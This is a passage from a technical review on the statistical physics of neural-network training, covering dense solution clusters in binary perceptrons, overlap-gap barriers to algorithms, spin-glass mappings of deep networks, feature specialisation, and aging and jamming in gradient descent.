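where the average runs over data sets and over the choice of w. They then changed how w is chosen, giving each solution a probability proportional to M(w, d)ʸ. At y = 0 every solution is equally likely, which brings back the isolated ones. Larger values of y favour solutions with many neighbours.

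Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perceptron has 2⁵⁰⁰ ordinary solutions, each with 2⁵⁰ others at distance d, and 2³⁰⁰ solutions in a dense region, each with 2²⁰⁰ others at that distance. If each solution is weighted by its number of neighbors at distance d raised to the power y, the ordinary solutions have a total weight of 2 to the power 500 + 50y, and the dense ones 2 to the power 300 + 200y. The ordinary solutions outweigh the dense ones by a factor of 2⁵⁰ at y = 1, but the dense ones outweigh the ordinary ones by 2¹⁰⁰ at y = 2. The two totals are equal at y = 4/3.

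Raising y too far makes the calculated entropy of the chosen solutions negative, which is impossible, so Baldassi and colleagues used the largest y that avoids this. At every load below capacity, they found a positive local entropy at small distances, meaning that exponentially many solutions lie close together. Near d = 0, the local entropy was almost as high as for a perceptron with no patterns to fit, where every weight setting is a solution. The dense regions shrink as the load rises and disappear at capacity.

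The shape of the local entropy curve changes at a load of about 0.77. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below this load, and that the structure breaks up above it, making the cores hard to find. That would fit well with algorithms failing at around 0.75. But above 0.77 the calculation violates geometric bounds in places, so its assumption of replica symmetry must be wrong there. I would therefore treat 0.77 as a rough guide.

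More direct support comes from a search algorithm designed to maximise local entropy instead of minimising the number of errors. It reached loads of at least 0.65 without getting trapped, in a time almost proportional to N. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* reports the same kind of dense, easily reached regions for weights with several allowed values.

### A large cluster, with proof

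All of this rested on simulations and replica calculations until Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that a rare, well-connected cluster exists. They call two solutions adjacent if they differ in one weight, and define a cluster as all the solutions that can be reached from one another through adjacent solutions. In the symmetric binary perceptron with N weights, at low enough load, a cluster of diameter N almost certainly exists, so a path of solutions connects two that differ in every weight. Since nearly all solutions are isolated, this cluster can hold only a tiny share of them. For the classic model, they prove a diameter of at least (1 − ε)N for any positive ε, if the load is low enough for that ε.

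The proof uses an algorithm that also finds such solutions in time proportional to N². It sets most of the weights arbitrarily and computes the resulting partial sum for every pattern. In the symmetric model these sums have to end up close to zero, so the algorithm sets the next block of weights by a majority rule that pushes the largest sums back towards zero. Later rounds repeat this with fewer patterns and fewer weights. Flipping one weight in the arbitrary first block and rerunning the later rounds gives another solution, and Abbe and colleagues show how to fill in a path between the two. Many such flips in a row produce a very long path.

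The theorem requires a very low load. At κ = 1, the proof uses a load of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or three patterns per billion weights, while the capacity is about 1.82 patterns per weight. The cluster presumably still exists at much higher loads, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

A second theorem of Abbe and colleagues covers every load below capacity in the symmetric model, though its clusters are smaller. It concerns solutions that keep every field within a narrower band than the rule requires. In the limit of large N, almost all of these solutions lie in clusters whose diameter is a fixed fraction of N. The earlier example, with 10,000 weights and 10,000 patterns at κ = 1, has about 2⁴⁴⁹³ solutions. By the same counting formula, about 2³³⁷⁷ of them keep every field between −0.9 and 0.9. Such solutions are therefore numerous, even though they make up only about one in 2¹¹¹⁶ of the total.

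### Do algorithms avoid the isolated solutions?

A large cluster could exist without any algorithm ending up in it. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, they proved that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. A stable algorithm that fails more often might still find isolated solutions, but with a probability of at most about 0.842.

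Gong and colleagues consider what happens to an isolated solution when the patterns change slightly. If a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, it would find one before the change and another close by afterwards, and the new one would have to be the only solution in that neighbourhood. But they show that the number of solutions near the old position fluctuates too much to be reliably equal to one.

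Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, show a stronger result for online algorithms, which set the weights one at a time and never revise them. At any load, the probability that such an algorithm outputs an isolated solution falls to zero as N grows. When an algorithm on course for an isolated solution has only a few weights left to set, only one choice of the remaining signs can work, because any other successful choice would be a neighbouring solution. The algorithm must therefore get every remaining sign right before it has seen the inputs that belong to the later weights, and Li and Schoenbach show that this almost never happens.

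Together with the proof of isolation, these theorems show that reliable algorithms of either kind find atypical solutions. The online theorem doesn't apply to algorithms that keep revising their weights, such as SBPI. For SBPI, the evidence from Baldassi and colleagues is numerical.

Baldassi and colleagues find that when a teacher perceptron provides the labels, SBPI's solutions also make fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions do. The teacher is isolated and resembles a typical solution in every way except that it makes no errors on new patterns. Averaging over all solutions would therefore mispredict both how well a trained perceptron performs and how freely it can move to other solutions.

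### Why do algorithms stop before capacity?

In the symmetric model, large clusters exist up to capacity, but the known efficient algorithms stop working far below it. So the existence of a large cluster can't fully explain when algorithms succeed. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) looked for an obstacle in the distances between solutions. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its solutions are either close together or far apart, with no overlaps in some intermediate range.

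For example, with 1,000 weights and 1,750 patterns at κ = 1, the expected number of solutions is about 2³⁶. That gives about 2⁷² pairs, most of which differ in roughly half of their weights. But the expected number of pairs that differ in exactly 20 weights, an overlap of 0.96, is about 2⁻³⁶, so fewer than one data set in 60 billion would contain such a pair.

Suppose a stable algorithm always finds a solution. We run it on one data set, then gradually replace the patterns until none of the original data remains, rerunning the algorithm after each small change. The overlap between its output and the original solution starts at 1 and ends low, because the final data set is unrelated to the first. Since the algorithm is stable, the overlap can't jump, so at some point it must fall in the gap. But Gamarnik and colleagues proved that the gap also holds between solutions to the different data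 sets along such a route, so the algorithm must have failed to find a solution at some step.

At κ = 1, Gamarnik and colleagues proved that the distances between pairs of solutions have a gap from a load of 1.71. For groups of three solutions, all at nearly the same distance from one another, the gap starts at 1.667. Larger groups give stronger results when κ is small. Solutions then exist up to a load of about 1/log₂(1/κ), while the best known algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, works up to a constant times κ². They proved that stable algorithms fail from a constant times κ² log₂(1/κ). At κ = 0.01, ignoring the constants, solutions exist up to a load of about 0.15, the Bansal and Spencer algorithm works up to about 0.0001, and stable algorithms fail from about 0.0007. The obstacle thus appears far below capacity and fairly close to the highest load at which the algorithm works.

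*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) lists several classes of algorithm that others have shown to be stable in various problems. They include Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise and so resembles ordinary training. But an overlap gap doesn't make a problem hard for every algorithm. Random systems of linear equations can have one, and Gaussian elimination solves them easily. Gamarnik and colleagues conjecture that the gap for very large groups of solutions marks the true limit for all efficient algorithms, but this remains unproved.

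Later work describes the structure a cluster must have for algorithms to find it. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) derive the exact limit of what a class of algorithms can achieve in a closely related optimisation problem. The class contains algorithms whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data, including many gradient-based methods. Their theory replaces the loose phrase "rare dense cluster" with a tree that branches at every scale and has solutions at its tips. Two solutions have a high overlap if their branches separate late.

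In *Finding the right path*, Barbier (2025) instead counts solutions that form connected chains in the symmetric model. He predicts that, at a given load, the chains become unstable at a critical value of κ, and a Monte Carlo algorithm found solutions up to roughly that value. He designed the algorithm to look for this kind of solution, so the agreement is weaker evidence about other algorithms. A follow-up, *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026), attributes the failure of local algorithms to barriers that surround the connected regions.

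In the classic model, mathematicians have recently narrowed the gap between what they can prove and what the heuristics achieve. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, determined the highest load any online algorithm can handle, which lies between 0.327 and 0.367 at zero margin. The best earlier guarantee for any fast algorithm was 0.1, which Li, Schramm and Zhou proved in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024). Jo and Lee also report that a computer-assisted proof by Shmalo has settled the numerical conditions on which the capacity of 0.833 still depended.

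| Patterns per weight | What happens at zero margin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's 1998 algorithm works below this load | Proof |
| 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm works up to this load | Proof |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm works below this load | Computer-assisted proof |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm works reliably above this load | Computer-assisted proof |
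| 0.69–0.75 | The four heuristics reach their limits | Simulation |
| 0.77 | The dense regions may break up | Replica calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Computer-assisted proof |

Between 0.367 and 0.75, the only evidence that fast algorithms work comes from simulations. Solutions still exist from 0.75 to 0.833, but no known fast algorithm finds them.

### Continuous weights and star-shaped regions

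Binary weights are an extreme case, because the smallest possible change is to flip a weight. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (Annesi et al., 2023) studies a model with continuous weights, the spherical perceptron with a negative margin. As with binary weights, typical solutions don't represent the whole set well. A solution drawn at random barely satisfies its worst pattern, but exponentially many others satisfy every pattern with a larger margin.

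These solutions are nested, with the higher margins further in. The innermost ones form a kernel, and the solution region is called "star-shaped" because a direct path from the kernel to almost any other solution stays inside the region. Two typical solutions can have a barrier on the direct path between them and still be connected through the kernel, so checking only the direct path would wrongly suggest that they sit in separate valleys. The result applies to the phase in which replica symmetry holds, so the region may still split into disconnected pieces at loads close to capacity.

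In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (2021), Baldassi and colleagues identify a transition in models with more weights than they need, at which a new set of atypical solutions appears. Learning algorithms seem to go to these solutions, and results were consistent across several networks and algorithms. On this account, training can fail even when a network has enough weights for solutions to exist, because the solutions that algorithms can reach may not exist yet.

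### Does a glassy census mean a glassy network?

In the binary perceptron at 0.4 patterns per weight, nearly all solutions are isolated, yet SBPI reaches one where a finite fraction of the weights can change without causing any errors. The first step of the glass claim therefore holds here, but the second step, that training gets stuck, does not.

Such a perceptron resembles a glass in that training leaves it far from equilibrium. In equilibrium at zero temperature, every solution is equally likely, so the perceptron would almost certainly be at an isolated one. Unlike a glass, however, the perceptron can rearrange itself, as its random walk shows.

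Training can still get stuck. Simulated annealing gets trapped in local minima that still have errors at loads where SBPI succeeds, so whether the outcome is glassy depends on the algorithm as well as the landscape. There may also be more than one well-connected cluster. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether their largest cluster is unique, so different algorithms might end up in different clusters and stay there.

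These theorems all concern random patterns, so they may not carry over to real data. Gong and Li's proof of isolation assumes that every input is independent of all the others, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated and the photograph's label depends on what it shows. Real data might remove the isolated solutions or destroy the dense clusters, and the theorems don't establish which. They do provide a counterexample to the claim that a trained network must be glassy if typical solutions are isolated, but they don't show where a real network ends up.

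In the teacher–student calculations, the labels follow a rule but the inputs are still random. Typical solutions remain isolated, so structure in the labels alone doesn't remove the isolation.

Baldassi and colleagues also extended one of their simple algorithms to networks with several layers of binary weights and trained these on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The networks fitted the training set perfectly and, with about ten million weights, misclassified only 1.25% of new digits. A random walk from the trained solution again revealed a large, dense cluster, and accuracy on new digits fell as the walk moved away from its starting point. This suggests that training can reach such clusters when the data are not random, although MNIST is an easy benchmark and a walk through one cluster can't show what typical solutions look like.

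## What does the theory predict for networks with hidden layers?

A perceptron has no hidden layers, so its theory doesn't cover learned features. Hidden layers learn features, but they make the calculation much harder because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

### A deep network as a spherical spin glass

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) wanted to explain why large networks perform about equally well regardless of their random starting weights. Their network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their summed input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. A signal can take many paths from an input to the output, passing through one unit in each layer. The network's output is a sum over the paths on which every unit is active. With H layers of weights, each path contributes one input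 multiplied by the H weights along it.

This resembles the p-spin spherical model, the reference glass of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, with p equal to H. To make the match exact, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that

- every path has its own independent, normally distributed input;
- every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input;
- the weights are so redundant that a few distinct values can replace them;
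- every product of H distinct values occurs about equally often;
- the squares of the weights have a fixed sum;
- for one of the two loss functions they use, whether an example adds to the loss is independent of the network's output.

For three layers of weights, the loss then becomes, up to constants,

L(w) = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ

where the X's are independent random numbers and Λ is the cube root of the number of paths. Known theorems about this model imply that nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band at the bottom. With three layers, the band runs from about −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, while the energy at a random point is close to zero on this scale. Bad minima are therefore very unlikely, but good ones are plentiful. At Λ = 1,000 the leading term of the formula gives about half a million on average. Moving from one of them to the lowest means crossing a barrier that grows with Λ, which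 takes exponentially long.

So the mapping predicts the first two steps of the glass claim, that many solutions are nearly equally good and that training gets trapped among them. Choromanska and colleagues compared the mapping with 1,000 small networks trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. Test losses clustered more tightly in wider networks. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so they argued that looking for the lowest training loss is of little use.

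However, these experiments can't confirm that there are a large number of minima. The networks had one hidden layer, so H = 2, and a quadratic energy on a sphere has only two minima, w and −w. We would also expect similar losses from different starts if all the solutions formed one connected region.

The assumptions are also very strong. A network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has a billion paths and about two million weights. The mapping gives each path its own random input, although the paths in the real network share 1,000 inputs, and it replaces a two-million-dimensional loss landscape with a 1,000-dimensional one. Averaging over active and inactive paths makes the output linear in the inputs, which removes the nonlinearity that makes deep networks useful. The labels drop out too, so a network learning to recognise wheels would have the same landscape as one memorising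 random labels. Finally, the mapping implies that training can't reach the lowest loss in a reasonable time, yet overparameterised networks routinely reach a training loss of about zero.

Choromanska and colleagues described the assumptions as "possibly unrealistic", and in 2015 three of them posed as an open problem whether some of the assumptions could be dropped. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLUs. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the mapping to networks with shortcuts between layers. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent studies use spin-glass models as simple test cases for gradient descent instead of deriving explicit links of this kind. The mapping is best read as a suggestion of what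 a high-dimensional landscape can look like.

### Freezing from the ends inward

In *From complex to simple*, Yoshino (2020) extended Gardner's calculation to deep networks and kept the nonlinearity. His network has L layers of N units, each with output +1 or −1, and must map αN input patterns to given outputs. He treats both the weights and the states of the hidden units as variables, and requires each unit's state to follow from the layer before it. Each layer then interacts only with its neighbours, and the fixed data appear only at the input and output. The calculation gives every layer its own overlaps, one for the weights and one for the units' responses.

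With few patterns, all the overlaps are zero, and Yoshino compares the solutions to a liquid. As random patterns are added, the layers next to the input and output freeze first, and the frozen regions spread inward. Their thickness is roughly proportional to ln α, so doubling the thickness requires squaring α. Replica symmetry breaking is most complex at the two ends and becomes simpler layer by layer toward the centre, which stays liquid if the network is deep enough.

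Two solutions from the same group would therefore have similar weights and unit responses near the input and the output, but unrelated ones in the middle. So the third step of the glass claim, that different solutions hold different features, would hold most strongly in the middle layers. But in this model, the weights in those layers are also the least stuck, because they can still rearrange freely.

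When a teacher network provides the outputs, the student's layers come to resemble the teacher's in the same order, from the ends inward. Yoshino calls this crystallisation, because the student now has a definite arrangement to find. He and his co-authors later extended the teacher–student theory and again predicted uneven learning across layers, as Barbier, Camilli and colleagues note in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025). Yoshino's later work concerns strongly overparameterised networks with a non-standard architecture.

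Yoshino also concludes that storage capacity grows exponentially with depth, which can't hold for very deep networks. By Cover's count, a unit with N weights can label αN patterns in at most about (eα)ᴺ ways. L layers of N such units can therefore produce at most about (eα) to the power LN² sets of outputs, out of 2 to the power αN² possible sets. The network can fit random outputs only if α is below about L log₂(eα), so capacity can grow only slightly faster than depth. The error probably comes from Yoshino's approximation, which neglects loops of interaction between layers. His prediction of a liquid centre is therefore more reliable for networks far below capacity. His simulations of learning do show glassy dynamics that vary from layer to layer, although the networks' finite width cuts them off.

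### How hidden units specialise

Suppose a teacher network has two inputs and two hidden units, one responding to x₁ and the other to x₂, and adds up their activations. If each unit squares its input, the output is x₁² + x₂². A student whose units respond to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 gives the same output for every input, and so does a student with any other rotation of the two directions. If the units cube their inputs instead, this rotated student no longer matches the teacher. For the input (1, 0), the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is about 0.71. With cubing, only a student whose units respond to x₁ and x₂ separately matches the teacher on every input.

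Most activation functions combine linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. With few examples, a student network can learn only the simpler parts, which many different sets of hidden units produce equally well. With enough examples it can learn the rest, and each of its units then aligns with one unit of the teacher. Physicists call this change the specialisation transition.

Theorists first studied hidden layers in committee machines, networks with only a handful of hidden units. In 2018, Aubin and colleagues rigorously justified the replica calculation for these networks. They also found conditions under which the data contain enough information to learn the teacher, the network that generated the labels, with low error, but a fast message-passing algorithm fails to reach that error.

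Committee machines are too narrow to express much. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) solves a network with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the number of inputs d. *Statistical physics of deep learning* extends this to more layers. The number of examples is αd², comparable to the number of weights. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, for example, there are 20,000 hidden weights, and α = 1 means 40,000 examples. The theory describes an ideal student with the same architecture as the teacher. The student averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, counting those that explain the data better more heavily.

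Below a critical α, this student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and none of its units resembles any particular teacher unit. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error doesn't depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) attributes it to a rotational symmetry, much like the one in the example with squares. Above the critical α, units start to specialise, beginning with those that have the largest readouts, or output weights. In a test where some readouts were three times larger than others, the units with smaller readouts specialised only at about 200,000 examples. When all readouts are equal, the units specialise together.

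In the universal phase, the student's individual units would look like arbitrary mixtures on inspection. The student hasn't yet learned the teacher's separate features, so the mixtures aren't hiding them. After specialisation, each aligned unit corresponds to one feature of the teacher. Locking into one arrangement therefore makes the features easier to read, which is the opposite of what the glass claim would suggest.

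The theory also predicts how similar two ideal students of the same data are, because the teacher is statistically equivalent to such a student. The two students' units are unrelated below the transition and match above it, apart from their order.

### Stuck before specialising

A network may fail to specialise during training even when it has enough data to do so. Barbier and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling weight settings that explain the data, from random starting weights. When the readouts took only a few distinct values, the error fell quickly to the level of the universal phase and stayed there. The time needed to escape grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, showed the same pattern.

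With ReLUs, Adam's error levelled off at twice the universal value, as the theory predicts for a single sampled network rather than an average over many. Widening the student to 500 hidden units, against the teacher's 100, lowered the error to roughly 1.2 times the universal value, about the same as averaging five samples, but didn't help the student specialise.

This plateau is a metastable state, which lasts a long time although a better state exists. It is closer to water that stays liquid below its freezing point because no ice crystal has formed than to a spin glass with many separate valleys. The ideal student has a replica-symmetric solution, so its weight settings don't split into groups. Averaging several samples from the plateau reduces the error, which shows that the sampler is still moving between different settings.

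Whether training gets stuck seems to depend on how much the teacher's features differ in importance. With readouts drawn from a normal distribution, Barbier and colleagues saw no clear sign of hardness, though they call their tests inconclusive. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied features of steadily decreasing importance. They found that feature i becomes learnable when

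(n/d) vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold set by the activation function. Here n is the number of examples, vᵢ the feature's readout, Δ the strength of the noise in the labels and ε the ideal student's remaining error. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, each with a sudden jump in overlap.

For instance, if vᵢ is proportional to 1/i, the tenth feature may need up to 100 times as many examples as the first. The number of learnable features then grows as the square root of the number of examples, until all are learnable. In tests with Adam, a student with about as many hidden units as learnable features came close to the ideal error, while wider students did worse because they also fitted directions that the data couldn't determine. Someone inspecting a wider student would therefore find some units that match nothing in the teacher.

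The evidence that training finds these features is weaker than the evidence that they are learnable. Nguyen and Barbier started their Monte Carlo runs with the learnable features already in place, and Barbier and colleagues started many of theirs at the teacher's weights. These runs can confirm the predicted overlaps, but they don't show how training would reach them from a random start.

With two hidden layers, the ideal student generally learns the first layer before the second. In a test with equal readouts, the Monte Carlo sampler got stuck after specialising only the first layer, and Adam specialised neither. Yoshino's networks instead freeze from both the input and output ends. One likely reason for the difference is that his networks have as many outputs as units per layer, so the data constrain the last layers directly, whereas Barbier and colleagues use a single output.

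### Features as spins

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, treat the features themselves as the spins. By features they mean the activations φ of the last hidden layer. These lie between −1 and +1 because the units use the tanh function, so Park and colleagues call them "soft spins". For one example, the squared error is then, up to a constant,

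E = ½ Σ Jⱼₖ φⱼ φₖ − Σ hⱼ φⱼ

where the couplings J come from the output weights, and the field h depends on those weights and the target. The variance of the initial weights sets the strength of the disorder, and the temperature is the learning rate (the size of each training step) divided by the batch size (the number of examples used per step). Cutting the batch from 100 examples to 10 therefore makes training ten times hotter.

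Park and colleagues identify three phases in a network with two hidden layers. In the ordered phase, the network learns well. In the jammed or disordered phase, the initial weights are too large, so the activations start close to −1 or +1, where the tanh curve is almost flat. The gradients nearly vanish and learning fails. In the third phase, the temperature is too high and random fluctuations prevent learning, as heat prevents spins from lining up in a paramagnet.

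This diagram is useful for choosing training settings, but it isn't evidence that learned features form a glass. The couplings aren't quenched, because training changes the output weights too. Even if they were fixed, E would be half the squared distance between the network's output and the target, plus a constant. As a function of the features, E would then be a single bowl without separate valleys. The jamming comes from the flat ends of the tanh curve, so it doesn't require frustration. A network that has trained successfully is in the ordered phase.

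### How far are these models from a language model?

Current language models are transformers, which alternate fully connected layers with attention layers that pass information between positions in a text. None of the models above has attention layers. Barbier and colleagues argue that their results may still be relevant, because fully connected networks are a main component of transformers and because language models are also trained on an amount of data proportional to their number of weights.

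| Model | What it shares with a transformer | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanska and colleagues | Many layers of trainable weights | Independent inputs on every path, no role for labels |
| Yoshino | Depth, and hidden activity that varies by layer | On/off units, random data or a random teacher |
| Barbier and colleagues | Wide layers, with data and weights in proportion | One output, a teacher with the student's own architecture |
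| Nguyen and Barbier | Features of unequal importance | Perpendicular features, random inputs |
| Park and colleagues | Training by stochastic gradient descent | Two hidden layers, squared error |

Barbier and colleagues did test their theory on non-random inputs, images of handwritten digits. It predicted the error well except when examples were scarce, but the labels still came from a random teacher. Nguyen and Barbier's model also has no more features than inputs, and with perpendicular features it has no superposition.

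Text has no teacher network, so nobody can check whether a language model's units have aligned with the correct teacher units. The prediction about two students is easier to apply to language models, because it requires only two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights.

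## Does training slow down the way a glass does?

During training, the loss usually falls steeply at first and then ever more gradually, much like the energy of a quenched glass. This resemblance alone is weak evidence of glassy behavior, because many systems that aren't glasses also relax slowly. Two studies therefore tracked the weights themselves and applied the tests that physicists use on glasses. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) examined ordinary training. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025) used artificial noise with an adjustable temperature, which makes the comparison with glasses closer but the training less like what is done in practice.

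### Four image classifiers and a 3-spin glass

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four networks to classify images. The first three were a small convolutional network, which scans the image with filters and has about 60,000 weights; a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights; and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer classifier with about 20 million. The fourth was a toy network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, included because theorists have proved for a similar model that bad local minima disappear when the hidden layer is large enough. They trained all four by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size and continued most runs long after the network classified every training image correctly.

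Baity-Jesi and colleagues used the p-spin spherical model, with variables interacting in groups of three, as the reference glass. They cooled it abruptly from infinite temperature to 0.5, which is below the temperature of about 0.61 where its motion becomes glassy.

To compare the two systems, they measured the mean squared displacement of the weights in the same way as for spins, with time counted in training steps. Suppose we train a network for 10,000 steps and measure how far its weights move in the next 1,000, then do the same after 100,000 steps. The network isn't aging if the two displacements are equal, but it may be aging if the second is smaller.

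The networks went through three stages. At first the loss barely changed, and the weights' displacement didn't depend on the waiting time t_w. Then the loss fell by roughly equal amounts each time the number of steps grew tenfold. During this stage the weights aged, meaning they took longer to move a given distance the longer training had run. The aging stopped once the loss was close to zero.

From then on the weights mostly diffuse, meaning that they spread out like random walkers. Showing this required correcting for the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which changes during training. The noise arises because gradients differ between examples, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured it as the variance of the individual examples' gradients around their mean. These gradients typically shrink as the network fits more examples, which would slow randomly moving weights even on a flat loss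 surface. After dividing each displacement by the noise strength at its waiting time, they found that the curves for different waiting times nearly coincided. The evidence for diffusion is better for the small networks, because the ResNet18 runs were too short to reach this stage cleanly and the curves matched less well in some deeper networks.

Like the networks, the 3-spin glass ages as its energy falls, but it keeps aging while the energy levels off. Its displacement also has a plateau, the sign of caging, that the networks' curves lack. Its energy levels off far above the lowest minima, which it could reach only by crossing high barriers. The networks' loss approaches zero in an ordinary training run, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that crossing barriers plays no visible part in training.

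Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the toy network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This time the loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times and then rose later for longer waiting times, much as in the 3-spin glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates overparameterised networks, which learn easily, from underparameterised ones, which behave like glasses.

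### Aging without traps

A single smooth valley can produce aging, so aging alone does not show that a landscape is rough and full of traps. For example, one weight w with loss w⁴ has its only minimum at zero. Gradient descent follows dw/dt = −4w³, so after a long time w is close to 1/√(8t). Halving w from its value at time t_w takes a further 3t_w, which is 300 units of time after the first 100 and 3,000 after the first 1,000. The weight slows down because the valley flattens towards the bottom, which shrinks the gradient.

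Baity-Jesi and colleagues similarly attributed the slowing in their networks to more and more directions in weight space becoming almost flat as the loss falls. Their toy network supports this explanation, because it aged like the others even though it probably has no traps.

Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks small enough that earlier researchers had mapped their minima. The networks have about 70 weights and train on 1,000 examples. The network with one hidden layer has about 10 known minima, the one with two has about 1,000, and the one with three has about 10,000. Yet the relaxation time grew with age in the same way in all three under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Even a network with three hidden layers of one neuron each behaved similarly, though a day-long search found only one pair of minima.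 One therefore can't infer the number of minima from the fact that a network ages.

Herrera Segura and colleagues trained networks too small to fit all 60,000 MNIST images and measured how long they took to move a fixed distance. This time grew as the network's age to the power 0.709 ± 0.017, so a network ten times older took about five times as long. The exponent was the same, within error, for networks of several widths.

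Slow relaxation can have a simple cause even in simulated structural glasses, which consist of particles instead of spins. In *Relaxation of quenched structural glasses*, Qu, Pan and Jin (2026) let the particles slide downhill in energy without noise, and their speed fell as a power of time. They attribute this slowing to caging, whereas earlier theories attributed it to saddle points, where few directions lead downhill. Each particle starts near the wall of a cage formed by its neighbours, where the force on it is very strong, and slows down as it moves towards the middle. A model of one particle among fixed neighbours gave a similar curve. Descent in the w⁴ valley also slows down, but without a cage, so even a close match between a loss curve and a glass's energy curve doesn't show what is slowing the network.

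### Particles with room to move

The toy networks with 10,000 and 10 hidden units differ much as loosely and tightly packed particles do. Soft balls in a large box can spread out until none touch. Their energy is then zero, and they still have room to move. If we keep adding balls, they eventually have to press against one another, and the packing becomes rigid. Physicists call this the jamming transition.

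Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, mapped this onto training. The weights correspond to the positions of the balls, and each training example corresponds to a pair of balls. Suppose an example has label y = ±1 and the network's output is f. Its shortfall, with the margin set to 1, is

Δ = 1 − yf

Under a quadratic hinge loss, an example adds ½Δ² to the loss if Δ is positive and nothing otherwise. Two balls contribute energy by the same formula, with Δ as the depth of their overlap. Fitting an example with enough margin therefore corresponds to separating two balls, and the number of examples per weight corresponds to the density of the balls. An underparameterised network is jammed, and adding enough weights to make it overparameterised gives it room to move.

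The mapping also suggests why enough weights prevent training from getting stuck. Consider a network with N weights and P examples, and suppose it has stopped at a minimum where the loss is small but not zero. The curvature of the loss there has two parts:

- Each unsatisfied example makes the loss curve upward along one direction in weight space. In the remaining directions this part is flat.
- The bending of the network's output makes the loss curve downward along some fraction C₀ of all the directions.

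At a true minimum, the loss can't curve downward in any direction, so the unsatisfied examples have to counteract every downward direction. This takes at least C₀N unsatisfied examples, and there are only P examples in total, so no such minimum can exist if C₀N is greater than P.

Geiger and colleagues measured C₀ at about 0.43 for networks with tanh units. A tanh network with 10,000 weights would therefore need at least 4,300 unsatisfied examples to have a minimum with positive loss, so a training set of 4,000 is too small for one to exist. For ReLU units C₀ is one half, but the loss landscape has kinks, which can hold the network in place along roughly another quarter of the directions. The argument therefore rules out bad minima in ReLU networks only when there are more than four weights per example.

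This argument relies on measured values of C₀, so it isn't a proof. It also requires the output to stay sensitive to nearly all the weights. If poorly chosen starting weights stop the signal from passing through the network, training can get stuck no matter how many weights there are.

In experiments, networks needed only about 0.35 weights per example to satisfy every example, less than a tenth of the four in the argument. Geiger and colleagues trained ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights on random data with random labels. With fewer than 2.8 examples per weight, training satisfied all of them. With more than 2.9, it left about 0.75 unsatisfied examples per weight. The jump was sudden and occurred at the same ratio for networks of different depths. Between 2.8 and 2.9, the networks still hadn't settled after ten million training steps.

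The landscape near the transition may also be more like that of a spin glass. Geiger and colleagues found that the shortfalls of the examples followed power laws there. In jammed particles, similar power laws appear alongside minima that form groups within groups and motion that happens in avalanches. Geiger and colleagues therefore suspect that a small change in the weights can abruptly change which examples a network fits, but the power laws are only indirect evidence of this.

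In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and found that the error on new images peaked at the transition. Beyond it, the error fell slowly as they added weights. Stopping training early removed the peak. The transition also occurred with fewer weights than it did for random data of the same size, which they attribute to the structure of the images.

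With cross-entropy, another common loss function, the training loss never reaches exactly zero. A network that already classifies every example correctly can still lower the loss by increasing its weights, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. The network changes more and more slowly, but it doesn't stop or get trapped.

### Ten thousand networks at a controlled temperature

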